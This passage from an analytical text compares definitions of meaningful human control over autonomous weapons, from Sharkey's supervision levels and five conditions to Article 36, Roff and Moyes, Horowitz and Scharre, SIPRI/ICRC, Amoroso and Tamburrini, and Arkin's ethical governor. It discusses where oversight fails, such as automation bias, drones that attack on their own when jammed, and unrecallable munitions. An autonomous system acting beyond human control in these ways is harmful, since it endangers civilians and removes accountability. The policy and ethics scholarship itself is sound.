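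At level 3, the program has drawn a box around the lorry and labelled it a target, and the operator must press a button to approve the attack. The video is the same, but the operator is now looking for a reason to refuse rather than working out what the men are doing. The label makes the objects look more like rifles, and nothing prompts the operator to look at the barn wall. Sharkey rejects this level because of automation bias, citing an experiment by the engineer Mary Cummings with a missile-control interface.

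At level 4, the program will attack the lorry in ten seconds unless the operator vetoes it. An operator who is unsure, or who is looking at another screen, in effect lets the attack happen. Sharkey argues that so short a time strengthens automation bias and leaves no room for doubt, and cites the Patriot missile system's attacks on friendly aircraft in the Iraq war. He also objects that international humanitarian law requires an attacker who doubts whether someone is a civilian to presume that they are, whereas at level 4 an operator's unresolved doubt ends in an attack. A longer veto period would reduce the time pressure but would not resolve the legal problem.

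At level 5, the operator sees nothing before the strike, though footage of the wreck may later show the rakes. The last human decision comes at launch, when someone sets the search area and the type of target.

Sharkey's psychological argument does not apply to level 5, because there is no human supervisor whom a computer's suggestion could mislead. His only reason for rejecting level 5 in the guideline is that it describes weapons that are autonomous in their critical functions. Sharkey and Brehm give a further reason, that even a machine that recognises objects well cannot assess whether a target is legitimate or whether the attack as a whole is permissible. Much like Human Rights Watch's claim, this is a claim about machines, and it needs evidence separate from the psychological argument. The case against levels 3 and 4 also depends on the machine, though less directly, because automation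 bias does more damage the more often the computer is wrong.

Deliberation can also let a target escape. If the men had been loading rifles, the lorry might have driven off while the commander was still asking about the farm. Sharkey does not weigh this risk in the guideline. In 2014, he argued that keeping a human in charge of targeting, with computers assisting, made better military sense and was more humane.

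### The five conditions for meaningful control

At the end of the guideline, Sharkey sets out five conditions that he considers necessary for meaningful human control of weapons. A commander or operator should:

1. be fully aware of the context and situation in the target area when starting a specific attack;
2. be able to perceive and react to anything that has changed since the planning of the attack, such as whether the target is still legitimate;
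3. take an active mental part in the attack;
4. have enough time to deliberate on the nature of the target, on whether the attack is necessary and appropriate, and on the incidental and accidental harm it may cause;
5. have a means of quickly suspending or aborting the attack.

These conditions are stricter than the one-line description of level 1. A commander who studied the farm for an hour before ordering the attack would still fail the second condition if the video froze before the workers' children climbed onto the lorry. If the video was working but nobody could divert a missile already on its way, the attack would fail the fifth condition.

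In February 2014, Sharkey and Brehm used nearly the same requirements to define "engaged human control". They attached the requirements to level 1 and used them to test whether level 2 was acceptable. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) also adopted them as "minimum necessary conditions" for meaningful control. ICRAC's wording required awareness of the target area, but only the 2018 guideline ties that awareness to a specific attack. Under the 2018 wording, a commander who understood the area when launching a weapon that strikes several times would not, by that alone, meet the condition for each later strike.

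The first condition is hard to take literally because nobody in a war has "full" awareness of a target area, even when standing in it. In practice the word has to mean something like "enough", and Sharkey does not say how much is enough. He also calls the conditions necessary but not sufficient, so an operator could meet all five and still decide to attack civilians.

### Sharkey's changing verdict on level 3

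In their February 2014 article, Sharkey and Brehm called level 3 "unacceptable". The next month, in a written summary for the Geneva expert meeting, Sharkey wrote that it "could be acceptable given the adequate time for deliberation". The 2018 guideline again calls it unacceptable. Sharkey's March summary was also slightly more lenient about level 2, accepting it alongside level 1 provided that the decision-making environment received adequate consideration. The article and the guideline say only that level 2 might or could be acceptable.

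Sharkey's view therefore did not simply harden between 2014 and 2018. He does not explain the difference in any of the three texts, but in the March summary the problem with level 3 is a lack of time, and he does not mention automation bias. In the other two, he relies on experiments in which people trusted a computer's solution and disregarded evidence against it, and so he rejects level 3 itself. Most likely, he was describing in March how level 3 might work under good conditions, and in the other versions how it tends to work.

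The March verdict fits better with the rest of Sharkey's scheme. In the guideline, he accepts that time and attention can counteract automation bias at level 2, even with a ranked list. An operator who always takes the top entry on a list is doing much the same as one who approves a single recommendation, so time should help at level 3 too. An operator with an hour, live video and a contact near the farm could meet all five conditions when considering a target selected by a program, but could not meet them with only ten seconds to choose from a list.

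There is still a practical argument for rejecting level 3 outright. Armed forces under pressure can cut the time for each decision while truthfully reporting that a human approves every attack. Outsiders can check that a weapon has an approval button far more easily than they can check whether the operator considers each attack before pressing it.

Some military writers accept level 3 with fewer reservations. Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?* treats a human's positive authorisation of an attack as enough for meaningful human control, but notes that requiring it gives up much of the advantage of autonomy, because human decisions can be slower and prone to mistakes. If Sharkey is right that a person needs unhurried time to approve a target properly, the loss of speed would be even greater.

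### Whether existing weapons reach level 1

Level 1 may sound like ordinary warfare before artificial intelligence. Sharkey and Brehm wrote that control limited to pressing a button to start an attack, or programming a weapon for a mission, would be very different from what people consider appropriate for existing weapons. Yet human control in some routine attacks seems to be much like that.

Ekelhof (2018), in *Autonomous weapons*, describes an F-16 pilot with orders to bomb a military compound on a cloudy night with heavy rain. The description is part of a research project that included interviews and conversations with more than 50 practitioners. Before take-off, the pilot receives the target's description and coordinates, an estimate of likely collateral damage, and recommended weapons and aim points. Intelligence staff, legal advisers and a commander have already vetted the target. The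 pilot loads the coordinates and flies to within range, and the bomb's computer suggests when to release it. The pilot presses the switch, and the bomb steers itself to the coordinates using satellite signals. The pilot typically never sees the compound, and he or she never gathers intelligence about it or analyses whether the attack is lawful.

This attack matches the one-line description of level 1, since people deliberated about the target beforehand. But the pilot does not meet most of Sharkey's conditions. The pilot does not know what is happening at the compound, could not see a civilian bus arriving, and has not deliberated about necessity or incidental harm. The pilot can call off the attack before releasing the bomb, but is unlikely to learn of a reason to do so.

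In *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, Ekelhof (2018) concludes that control is "distributed" among the people who set the objectives, approve targets, estimate collateral damage and impose restrictions, as well as the person who fires. Those earlier decisions are often made before anyone has chosen a weapon. Ekelhof argues that any account of human control should start from these military practices.

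The same difficulty arises with other long-range weapons. An artillery crew may fire at a location it cannot see, relying on an observer or older information. A cruise missile can fly for an hour or more towards a target that planners studied at length, and a crowd may gather there during the flight. In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, Horowitz and Scharre (2015) give the example of a fighter pilot who fires at an enemy aircraft beyond visual range. The pilot may have only seconds to decide, relies entirely on sensors and computers for information, and then leaves the guidance to more computers. They consider this meaningful human control, and argue that any usable definition has to account for how armed forces already use weapons.

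Sharkey describes level 1 as an ideal, but he also calls the five conditions necessary for meaningful control. If one person has to meet all of them, the F-16 attack does not qualify. Sharkey could reply that common practice may still be bad practice, but a treaty with that requirement would restrict many weapons that nobody regards as autonomous, and few governments would sign it. The conditions are more plausible if a commander's staff and the pilot can meet them together. The staff then supply the deliberation, and the remaining weakness is that nobody can see through the cloud. That matters less for a fixed military compound with a low risk to civilians than it would for a lorry on a farm.

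But if a team can share control, defenders of autonomous weapons can argue, as Roorda (2015) does in *NATO's Targeting Process*, that the team exercises enough control before launch. Roorda holds that weapons that perform targeting tasks without direct human input could be lawful in many situations, as long as the state follows steps like NATO's and humans make the critical decisions about when and how to use the weapon. On this view, even a level 5 weapon could be under human control.

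The F-16 mission does not support going that far. People chose that particular compound, considered the likely harm from bombing it and approved the attack. With an autonomous weapon, nobody would have considered the particular lorry it went on to hit. Sharkey's levels show this difference, which is easy to miss once control is spread over a whole organisation.

### Defensive guns and weapons that change mode

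Guns that shoot down incoming missiles and shells do not fit the scheme easily. Sharkey and Brehm observed that operators of the C-RAM and the Phalanx can do little more than switch them on and off. This would put the guns at level 4 or 5, both of which Sharkey calls unacceptable. Yet in March 2014 he wrote that such systems may be acceptable against military objects. Like Human Rights Watch, he cited their fixed position and the low risk to civilians. He added that they perform only a small set of actions and that people constantly watch them and can shut them down.

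These reasons have little to do with who selects the target. The ICRC (2016) took a similar view of defensive weapons, concluding that effective control seemed to require limits on their task, targets, area and time of operation, and a procedure for switching them off. Sharkey's levels include none of these limits. A gun firing at a shell over the sea and a drone searching for people in a town could both be at level 4, although they pose very different dangers to civilians. The verdicts are most convincing for attacks on land that could hit people or civilian objects, and Sharkey's exception for defensive guns suggests he did not mean to apply them uniformly.

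A weapon that changes mode is also hard to place on a single scale. A drone might send its operator pictures and wait for approval, but attack by itself if jamming cut the radio link. It would start the mission at level 3 and could end it at level 5. The South Korean sentry robot, which reportedly had an automatic mode, would change levels whenever its operators changed the setting.

The engineers who developed supervisory control knew about such changes. On their undersea arm, a person could share a task with the computer or trade control back and forth, so one job could involve several levels. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan later listed ten problems of supervisory control in modern warfare, including "adaptive automation", in which the level changes during the work, and choosing an appropriate level of automation.

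Different parts of a task can also be at different levels at once. In Ekelhof's F-16 mission, people chose the target, a computer recommended when to release the bomb and a pilot acted on the recommendation, and the bomb then steered itself. These three functions were at roughly levels 1, 3 and 5. FAS's *Greater Autonomy for Unmanned Military Systems Urged* (2012) reports that the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, used "autonomy" in this narrower sense, to mean the automation of a particular function within programmed limits. Sharkey avoids some of the problem by grading only the selection of the target and the decision to attack it. But a program can influence that decision earlier, by determining which of a hundred video feeds an analyst watches, and the weapon could still count as level 1.

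Human performance also does not necessarily change in step with the level. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) describes an experiment on a control task in which performance was worse when people and a computer worked out the options jointly than when either did so alone. The experiment did not test weapons, and at Sharkey's level 2 the program draws up the list of options without help. The result is still a reason not to assume that a level in the middle of the scale is safer than a more automated one because a person does more of the work.

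One solution is to grade each attack instead of each weapon. The 2018 conditions support this because they refer to a specific attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) use slightly modified levels in "if-then" rules that match the level to the circumstances. Grading attacks works well for rules on use, because a commander can be told to keep the drone at level 1 or 2 over a town. It is less help to a government that has to decide whether to develop or buy the drone before any attack has taken place. Grading a weapon by its least supervised mode would classify the drone that attacks when jammed as weakly supervised, but also many naval guns that crews switch to automatic only under missile attack.

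Human control then depends largely on who can change the mode. *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation* calls this power "invocation authority". Designers can give it to the operator, to the computer, or to both, with each suggesting changes for the other to approve. A sailor who switches a gun to automatic has at least seen the situation in which it will fire, but a drone that switches because it has lost contact may do so without its operator knowing.

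## What "meaningful" control requires: the main definitions

Sharkey's five conditions are among the strictest of several definitions of meaningful human control. The others come from campaigners, security researchers, philosophers and lawyers. All of them require more than a person who presses a button when a computer gives the signal. They differ on what the person must control and whether the person can exercise that control in advance.

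An example helps to compare the definitions. A commander learns that enemy rocket launchers, which look like long lorries, are hidden in farmland. She releases a loitering munition, a small armed drone that circles until it finds a target and then dives into it. She sets it to search a 10 km by 10 km square for up to two hours and attack any vehicle that matches the launcher's shape. The square contains two villages. The munition has no radio link, so nobody can see what it finds or call it back. It strikes 95 minutes after launch. A lorry travelling at 50 km/h can cross the square in 12 minutes, so the traffic at the time of the strike may be quite different from what the commander saw in her last photographs.

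### Control over individual attacks

The phrase "meaningful human control" entered the debate through an argument about British policy. In March 2013, a minister told the House of Lords that weapons would "always be under human control". Yet a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note had described letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors as "only a small technical step". According to the note, this would be legal if the system properly assessed the principles of international humanitarian law. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) welcomed the minister's promise but found it too vague. Some human always sets the limits of a weapon's mission, so a government could describe almost any weapon as under human control.

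Article 36 therefore asked for *meaningful* control, and for control over each individual attack. It set out three minimum requirements:

- *Information*: the operator and the planners know enough about the target area, the aims of the mission, the reason for suggesting a particular object as a target, and the immediate and longer-term effects of attacking it there.
- *Action*: a human operator starts the attack by a positive act.
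- *Accountability*: the people who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for its outcome.

Amoroso and Tamburrini's *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?* credits Article 36 with making the phrase central to the debate, though it notes an earlier use in writing on robotic warfare from about 2001. The Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) adopts Article 36's meaning, which is control over when, where and how people use a weapon, what or whom they use it against, and the effects of its use.

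Article 36 accepted that one attack can include several objects, but held that control stops being meaningful when a weapon carries out several attacks that each need fresh thought about the target, the surroundings and the likely effects. Its reason was partly legal. The Ministry of Defence had treated distinction and proportionality as hard problems that a machine might eventually solve. Article 36 replied that no formula fixes the point at which civilian harm becomes excessive. It argued that the law depends on people who make that judgment, debate it and choose to obey, so handing the judgment to machines would change the law even if particular attacks turned out well.

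The commander in the example meets the requirement of action because she launches the munition. She can meet the requirement of accountability if her army will hold her responsible. The requirement of information is harder to meet, because no particular vehicle has been selected at launch, so she cannot know why the munition will select it or who will be standing nearby. If she released twelve munitions over the same square, they could strike an hour and several kilometres apart, and Article 36's objection to multiple attacks would also apply.

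A smaller square might meet the requirement. Article 36 noted that some weapons, such as anti-missile guns on ships, already fire on sensor readings alone. Defenders of these weapons usually argue that the operator understands the sensor and limits where and for how long it works. Article 36 complained that British doctrine contained no guidance on how tight those limits should be, but it did not propose any figures itself.

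Richard Moyes, Article 36's managing partner, developed the definition with the political scientist Heather Roff for the CCW experts' meeting of April 2016. Roff and Moyes, in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, started from two premises. One is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control whatsoever. The other is that a person who presses "fire" because a computer indicates a target, without understanding the situation, does not have control in any substantive sense. To describe what lies between a machine on its own and a person in real control, they listed four key elements:

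1. The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent. It breaks down safely, and users can find out why it acted as it did.
2. The user has accurate information about the outcome sought, the technology and the context.
3. A human acts while that information is still relevant, and timely intervention remains possible afterwards.
4. There is accountability to a certain standard, which extends to the organisations that produced the system.

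Roff and Moyes spread these elements over three stages. Before a conflict, designers, buyers and trainers build control into the weapon and specify the conditions in which it behaves predictably. During the conflict, a commander weighs what the weapon is likely to achieve in a particular place against the risk of unwanted harm. After an attack, armies and courts hold people accountable.

The middle stage matters most to Roff and Moyes. They require human control at the tactical level, where soldiers carry out particular attacks, and do not accept a general's orders for a whole campaign as a substitute. A weapon may not go on from one attack to the next unless a human orders it to and makes a new legal judgment. They worry that armies would otherwise stretch the word "attack", because the law requires precautions for each attack but does not fix how long an attack lasts or how much ground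 it covers. If two hours of searching over 100 square kilometres count as a single attack, one judgment covers everything the weapon does in that time, and the commander knows very little about each strike.

The munition does poorly on this definition too. The commander acts at the tactical level and may understand the machine well, but her information goes out of date and nobody can intervene. However, Roff and Moyes allow the intervention to come from another system or process, so a second sensor that aborted the dive if it detected people might be enough. This would be human control only in an extended sense, and the claim is more plausible if the commander chose the sensor's settings with this farmland in mind than if the manufacturer set them years earlier.

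### Control as armed forces already exercise it

Horowitz and Scharre objected to definitions that no army has ever met. They criticized Sharkey's conditions, in the version that ICRAC adopted, arguing that commanders have lacked full awareness of the target area since at least the invention of the catapult, and that nobody can call back a thrown stone. They preferred Article 36's requirement of "adequate" information.

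To find out what adequate might mean, they looked at how people control weapons in ground, air and naval combat, and at the automatic defences against missiles and rockets that at least 30 countries then had. From what these cases had in common, they drew three essential components:

1. Human operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons.
2. They have sufficient information to ensure that their action is lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the context.
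3. Engineers have designed and tested the weapon, and the operators have had the training, to ensure effective control over its use.

Different people may hold different parts of the information. A pilot can rely on the staff who chose a target, as long as each person answers for their own part. Horowitz and Scharre thought autonomy worsens the danger that a weapon that is lawful when it works could malfunction and attack many wrong targets before anyone stops it. The third component addresses this danger, but they did not require that an operator be able to abort an attack after launch.

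The loitering munition can pass this test. The commander made a conscious decision, a rocket launcher is a military objective, and she may know from trials how often the munition mistakes a farm lorry for a launcher. The missing radio link does not matter if what she knows at launch lets her reasonably conclude that a strike anywhere in the square would be lawful. She cannot conclude that if the launchers tend to park in village streets, and the attack then fails on the second component.

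Horowitz and Scharre are right that governments will not accept a definition that outlaws most artillery. But long use of a weapon suggests that states will defend it more strongly than it suggests that users control it. The comparison with a thrown stone is also weak in one respect, because the thrower picks the target and the stone lands within seconds. Horowitz and Scharre wanted a definition to capture what is new about autonomy, yet none of their components limits how long or how widely a weapon may search. They do mention time limits among the useful safeguards in weapon design.

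### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, of Delft University of Technology, approached the problem through theories of free will. They wanted an account that would also apply to self-driving cars and engineers could use as a design requirement. They borrowed the idea of "guidance control" from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. Roughly, people have guidance control over an action if it comes from their own decision-making and that decision-making would have responded to a good reason to act differently. A person acting under an irresistible compulsion lacks it. The theory does not require the will to be free from all causes, so it does not imply that human responsibility disappears whenever a machine takes over a decision.

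Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, extended this idea to actions that people carry out through machines. They proposed two necessary conditions:

- *Tracking*: the system can respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its surroundings.
- *Tracing*: it is always possible to trace the outcome of the system's operation back to at least one human in the chain of design and use.

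Neither condition requires a person in the loop, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explain why a person's presence is not enough. The operator may be able to influence only a minor part of what happens, may have too little information or too few options, may be unable to react appropriately in the circumstances, or may misunderstand what the machine can do.

The munition fails on tracking. The commander would have a strong reason to hold fire if the launcher had stopped beside a school or its crew were standing next to it with their hands up. The munition responds only to the vehicle's shape, so it would attack anyway. Tracing is easier to satisfy, since the commander chose the weapon, the place and the time. But her name on the launch order would not be enough if she had no way of understanding what the munition could and could not recognise. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful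 Human Control*, says the purpose of the concept is to avoid "responsibility gaps", situations in which no moral agent is responsible.

On this account, a more capable machine can be under more human control. A munition that recognised bystanders and broke off its dive would track the commander's reasons better than the crude one, even though nobody would supervise it more closely. This is an advantage if control is supposed to make weapons do what responsible people want. But such tracking is hard to verify, because many reasons might count against a strike and a test range can reproduce only some of them. The people in the chain may also have different reasons. A manufacturer might make the munition break off whenever it detects a bystander, while a commander under rocket fire might lawfully accept some risk to one.

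### Limits on the weapon, the surroundings and the interaction

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) presented the results of a joint project of the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). They noted that the law requires value judgments, that facts change before a strike, and that a weapon's effects are hard to predict. The user must be able to foresee those effects, which is difficult even when the program follows simple fixed rules, because the same output has different consequences in different surroundings.

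Experts at the project's workshop in Stockholm in June 2019 disagreed about whether better technology could remove these difficulties. Some thought that the more sophisticated a weapon became, the less its user would need to control it during an attack. Others thought that the law requires people to make the judgments however good the weapon is. But both groups expected users to apply three kinds of control:

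- *Control over the weapon's parameters of use*, such as the type of target, the task, the area, the duration and the size of the effects, together with ways to deactivate the weapon or make it fail safely.
- *Control over the environment*, by using the weapon only where there are no civilians or by keeping them out during the operation.
- *Control through human–machine interaction*, so that the user can supervise the weapon and intervene where necessary.

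The user needs a combination of these measures that gives reasonable certainty about the weapon's effects and the ability to limit them as the law requires. Boulanin and colleagues added that ethical concerns may require tighter constraints, particularly on weapons that target people.

The commander has applied only the first kind of control. She has limited the target type, the area and the time, but has not kept civilians away and cannot intervene. Over farmland with two villages, her limits are probably too loose to give reasonable certainty. She could improve the plan by shrinking the square to 1 km a side (a hundredth of the area), cutting the search to ten minutes, closing the roads, or choosing a munition with a video link. Boulanin and colleagues do not say how much of one measure makes up for the absence of another, so careful lawyers could still disagree about the improved plan.

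They do specify when the commander has to be satisfied. Like the ICRC in its 2026 paper, they treat the attack as starting when the munition is activated, because from then on it endangers everything in the square that fits the target profile. Since the ICRC also counts each engagement separately, a commander who released twelve munitions would have to be satisfied at launch about each of up to twelve attacks. This would achieve much of what Roff and Moyes wanted from the word "meaningful", since an army could no longer cover many strikes by calling them one attack.

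### Rules that vary with the mission

Amoroso and Tamburrini doubt that any single standard can suit both a gun that shoots down missiles and a drone that hunts for vehicles. They begin with three functions of human control. It must act as a fail-safe, so that a malfunction does not lead to an attack on civilians or to excessive harm. It must allow someone to be held legally responsible. And it must ensure that a moral agent, rather than a machine, makes the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property.

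Amoroso and Tamburrini (2020), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Meaningful Human Control*, tested three uniform policies against these functions and rejected each as a general rule. Under "boxed autonomy", humans fix the target type, area and time beforehand, and the weapon then operates on its own. This resembles the "wider loop" that the Dutch government has advocated, in which commanders exercise control at the planning stage. Boxed autonomy suits known targets in a well-mapped area, but it cannot deal with legal problems that nobody foresaw at activation. "Denied autonomy" forbids any autonomy in selecting and attacking targets, so it would rule out missile defences that few people object to. "Supervised autonomy" lets a human override the weapon, but this supervision may become a formality as weapons get faster.

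They proposed "if-then" rules instead. The "if" part describes the mission, the place and the way the weapon works. Relevant facts include whether the task is defensive, whether planners already know the target, whether civilians are present, and whether the weapon loiters, learns or operates in a swarm, all of which make it less predictable. The "then" part prescribes one of Sharkey's levels, in slightly modified form. Level 1 or 2 is the default for every weapon, and states could agree on exceptions such as these:

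- If the weapon only defends against objects such as incoming missiles, then level 4, a human veto, may be acceptable.
- If humans chose the target during planning, or if the surroundings are as simple as the high seas, and poor communications rule out closer control, then level 3, human approval, may be acceptable.
- If limits on area and time are so strict that every targeting decision is reliably traceable to a human, then even level 5 may be acceptable.

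In the summary of their 2019 report, they had rejected level 5 without exception, so the last rule is a concession. It does not help the commander, because her munition works at level 5, loiters near villages and looks for a target whose position nobody knows. Amoroso and Tamburrini discuss a very similar weapon, Israel's Harpy NG, which can patrol an area for several hours. They point out that if civilians enter the area, the facts that justified the launch may no longer hold, so a human still has work to do during the mission.

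The default is the most useful part of the proposal. It requires close human control of any weapon that states have not discussed or cannot agree about, whereas the other definitions leave such cases open. A government that wants less control must then make the case for it. This is also the proposal's main political weakness, because it gives a government with advanced weapons little reason to sign.

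### The same munition in other circumstances

Two changes to the example show what each definition is sensitive to. In one, the munition sends live video to an operator who has time to stop the dive. In the other, it again has no link, but it searches a stretch of desert that the army has closed off and that contains no civilians. The likely verdicts are as follows:

| Definition | Farmland, no link | Farmland, live video and a veto | Closed-off desert, no link |
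|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | Fails: no information about the particular target | Passes if the operator can assess the target | Unclear: the commander knows the surroundings but not the target |
| Roff and Moyes | Fails: stale information and no intervention | Passes if the technology is predictable enough | Fails, unless another system can intervene |
| Horowitz and Scharre | Passes if a strike anywhere in the square would be lawful | Passes more easily | Passes |
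| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Fails on tracking | Passes if the operator understands the system and can react | Comes closer, but the munition would ignore a surrender |
| Boulanin and colleagues | Probably fails: the limits are too loose | Probably passes | Probably passes |
| Amoroso and Tamburrini | Fails: level 5 | Fails: level 4 is only for defence | Fails: level 3 is the minimum |

The video link changes most of the verdicts, but not that of Amoroso and Tamburrini, who think a power of veto encourages automation bias and accept it only for defence. The definitions divide differently over the desert. An empty area can replace a human supervisor if the main purpose of control is to protect civilians, but not if a person must be able to decide about the particular strike.

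Part of the disagreement is about what control attaches to. Article 36, like Roff and Moyes, attaches it to the attack, so the same munition can be acceptable in one attack and unacceptable in another. The treaty proposal of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots attaches it partly to the weapon, because it would ban weapons that by their nature operate without meaningful control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven attach it to a larger system that includes the designers, and Ekelhof's account of "distributed" control takes in much of the military institution. When control attaches to a wider system, good work in one part can more easily make up for a gap in another. A munition that nobody can watch might be considered acceptable because the legal review was careful and the staff were well trained. Wider definitions describe how armies work more accurately than a focus on the person who launches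 the weapon, but they also make failures harder to find, since an institution nearly always has some human control somewhere.

The definitions differ just as much over control in advance. Horowitz and Scharre allow it, and Boulanin and colleagues allow it if the limits are tight enough. Roff and Moyes accept it only while the commander's information remains relevant, and they also want intervention to be possible. These positions are closer than they look, because each depends on whether the commander's judgment at launch still holds at the moment of the strike. That depends on how fast the relevant facts change compared with how long the weapon searches. A two-hour search may be short enough in a closed-off desert, but even two minutes may be too long in a village street. A limit of 10 km or two hours is therefore little evidence by itself that an attack is under control.

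This comparison does not resolve the objection on principle. Amoroso and Tamburrini require a moral agent to decide about life and death, however well the commander predicted the result. Even if her forecast was perfect, she decided to attack launchers in general, and nobody decided to kill this crew. Gunners who shell a map reference do not decide about particular people either, so the principle needs an explanation of why a search by a machine is different. The best candidate explanation is that the gunners at least chose the place and the moment.

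### Is "meaningful" an empty word?

Horowitz and Scharre warned in 2015 that without a clear definition, "meaningful human control" could become an "empty platitude" that appeared to solve the problem but only shifted the argument to the word "meaningful". In *Taming Killer Robots*, Cook wanted states to adopt meaningful human control as an additional legal standard for all weapons, but called it useless and potentially harmful without further refinement, and proposed a three-factor test. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven objected that policymakers and engineers could not tell which regulations and design guidelines followed from the phrase.

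Roff and Moyes replied that diplomats had focused on the wrong word. "Meaningful" only indicates that states still have to work out what form of control is necessary, and the threshold they set is a political choice. Article 36 had likewise treated "appropriate", "significant" and "necessary" as expressing the same or a similar idea. Boulanin and colleagues thought the official terms, including the American "appropriate levels of human judgment", all reflect a wish to keep a human element in the use of force.

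Some writers regard the vagueness as useful. Amoroso and Tamburrini speak of its "constructive ambiguity". Governments that would not support a ban, and could not agree on what an autonomous weapon was, could still discuss human control, which diplomats understand without technical training. The phrase also shifted the discussion from where automation ends and autonomy begins to what people ought to do. Amoroso and Tamburrini report that in 2018 all five permanent members of the UN Security Council accepted that humans should stay involved to some extent. Russia said that it did not doubt the need for human control over the machine. China found the concept "rather general" and asked for more detail.

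Russia's statement created no obligation, and it did not keep Russia from building V2U drones that no operator could call off. A government can endorse human control in general and still build a weapon that would lack meaningful human control under most of these definitions.

Calling the phrase "meaningful human control" empty goes too far. Every definition here rules out a person who presses a button whenever a light comes on, and requires someone who understands the situation well enough to be responsible for the result. International humanitarian law also relies on words with no numerical threshold, such as "excessive" and "feasible", but armies can work with them because decades of manuals, training and trials have given them content. "Meaningful human control" has no such history, and it is least clear about the weapons now in dispute. If a treaty contained only the phrase, one party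 could cite Horowitz and Scharre to justify releasing the munition over the farmland, and another could cite Amoroso and Tamburrini to condemn it.

The ambiguity therefore helps governments start talking but does harm once they write rules, because a designer needs to know whether to fit a radio link and a commander needs to know how long a weapon may search near a village. Campaigners seem to have reached a similar conclusion, since Human Rights Watch now accepts the CCW draft's wording without "meaningful" and presses for specific prohibitions instead.

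## The case for regulating autonomous weapons without a ban

Most opponents of a ban still want autonomous weapons to be regulated. They argue that the law of war already forbids the attacks campaigners fear, that commanders can use some of these weapons lawfully today, and that a ban would rule out future weapons that might kill fewer civilians than human soldiers do. On this view, governments should test each weapon, restrict where commanders may use it, and punish people who misuse it.

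### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin tried to build the law into the weapon with software he called an "ethical governor", after the governor that kept James Watt's steam engine from running too fast. The software sits between the program that proposes an attack and the weapon that would carry it out, and it can only allow or block the attack. In *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*, Arkin, Ulam and Duncan define P as the set of ethically permissible lethal responses. A proposed response ρ goes ahead if it belongs to P. Otherwise the governor replaces ρ with the "null response", so the weapon does not fire. The governor also notifies the planning software, which can look for another way to carry out the mission, and tells the operator which constraint the attack might have broken.

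Suppose a drone has orders to destroy rocket launchers and finds one parked near a farmhouse. The check would run roughly as follows:

1. The drone turns its sensor readings into evidence: the vehicle is probably a launcher, the house is 60 metres away, and two people are standing outside.
2. The governor compares this evidence with a list of prohibitions from the law of war and the rules of engagement. Each gives a yes-or-no answer, and one violation is enough to block the attack.
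3. The governor checks that the drone's orders call for attacking this target, since the absence of a prohibition is not enough.
4. If the attack passes, the governor calculates proportionality. It tries different weapons, aim points and release positions, and estimates for each the chance of destroying the launcher and the likely harm to civilians. It tolerates more harm for a more important target. If no option stays within the limit, the drone does not fire.

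In an invented example of the last step, a large bomb has a 95% chance of destroying the launcher and is expected to kill two civilians, while a small missile has an 80% chance and is expected to kill 0.1. If the limit for a launcher is 0.5 expected civilian deaths, the governor rejects the bomb and allows the missile, but it rejects both if the limit is 0.05.

The yes-or-no step suits a computer better than the calculation does. Arkin told Weng that much of the work was based on first-order predicate logic, a formal language for rules such as "if x is a hospital, do not attack x". But the logic cannot correct errors in the sensor data, so if the sensors mistake a hospital for a barracks, the governor will apply the rule correctly and still allow the attack.

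Human Rights Watch's main reply was that no simple algorithm could judge proportionality. The launcher example supports this. The program compares munitions competently, but the hard question is how many civilian deaths a launcher is worth. Someone answered that question by entering 0.5, without knowing about this farmhouse or how the battle was going. Arkin could answer that a human had therefore made the moral judgment, and that commanders also set limits for their troops in advance. This answer is fair when the target's value is stable, as with a radar station, but weaker when its importance changes by the hour.

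Human Rights Watch also objected that even a machine with human-level reason would lack mercy. An army could program a governor with rules stricter than the law, such as never firing at children, even armed ones. That would reproduce some of a merciful soldier's restraint, but only in situations that somebody had foreseen.

### Frightened and angry soldiers

Arkin claimed that his robots could behave better than soldiers, not that they would be perfect. A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold fire until it is more certain of its target, even if waiting means its own destruction. It also would not act out of revenge for dead friends. Arkin cited a 2006 survey by the US Army's medical service in which about a tenth of the soldiers and Marines questioned in Iraq admitted to mistreating non-combatants by hitting them or needlessly damaging their property. He also expected a robot fighting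 alongside soldiers to record and report their crimes, which might deter some of those crimes.

Disciplined, well-informed people also make mistakes. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in August 2009, 20 hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was closing in. He authorised them to fire, they fired at the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks a computer that flagged contradictions between his sources might have helped. He still wants a human to decide in close combat on the ground, where a figure at a window may be hanging out washing or preparing to shoot, but he accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean.

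*Beyond the Ban* compares how well machines and human soldiers can obey the law, which is the right comparison if the aim is to protect civilians. But the human soldier in the comparison should have good computers too. Arkin's argument is strongest when machines are compared with a frightened infantryman with a rifle, and weaker when they are compared with a drone pilot who is in no danger and has time to look again.

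### Unlawful weapons and unlawful attacks

Michael Schmitt, a law professor at the US Naval War College, wrote that he and Human Rights Watch generally agreed on key issues but disagreed about *Losing Humanity*. His main criticism was that the report blurred the distinction between rules that prohibit a weapon in all circumstances and rules that prohibit particular attacks, whatever the weapon. For example, shooting a prisoner with a rifle is a crime even though the rifle is a lawful weapon.

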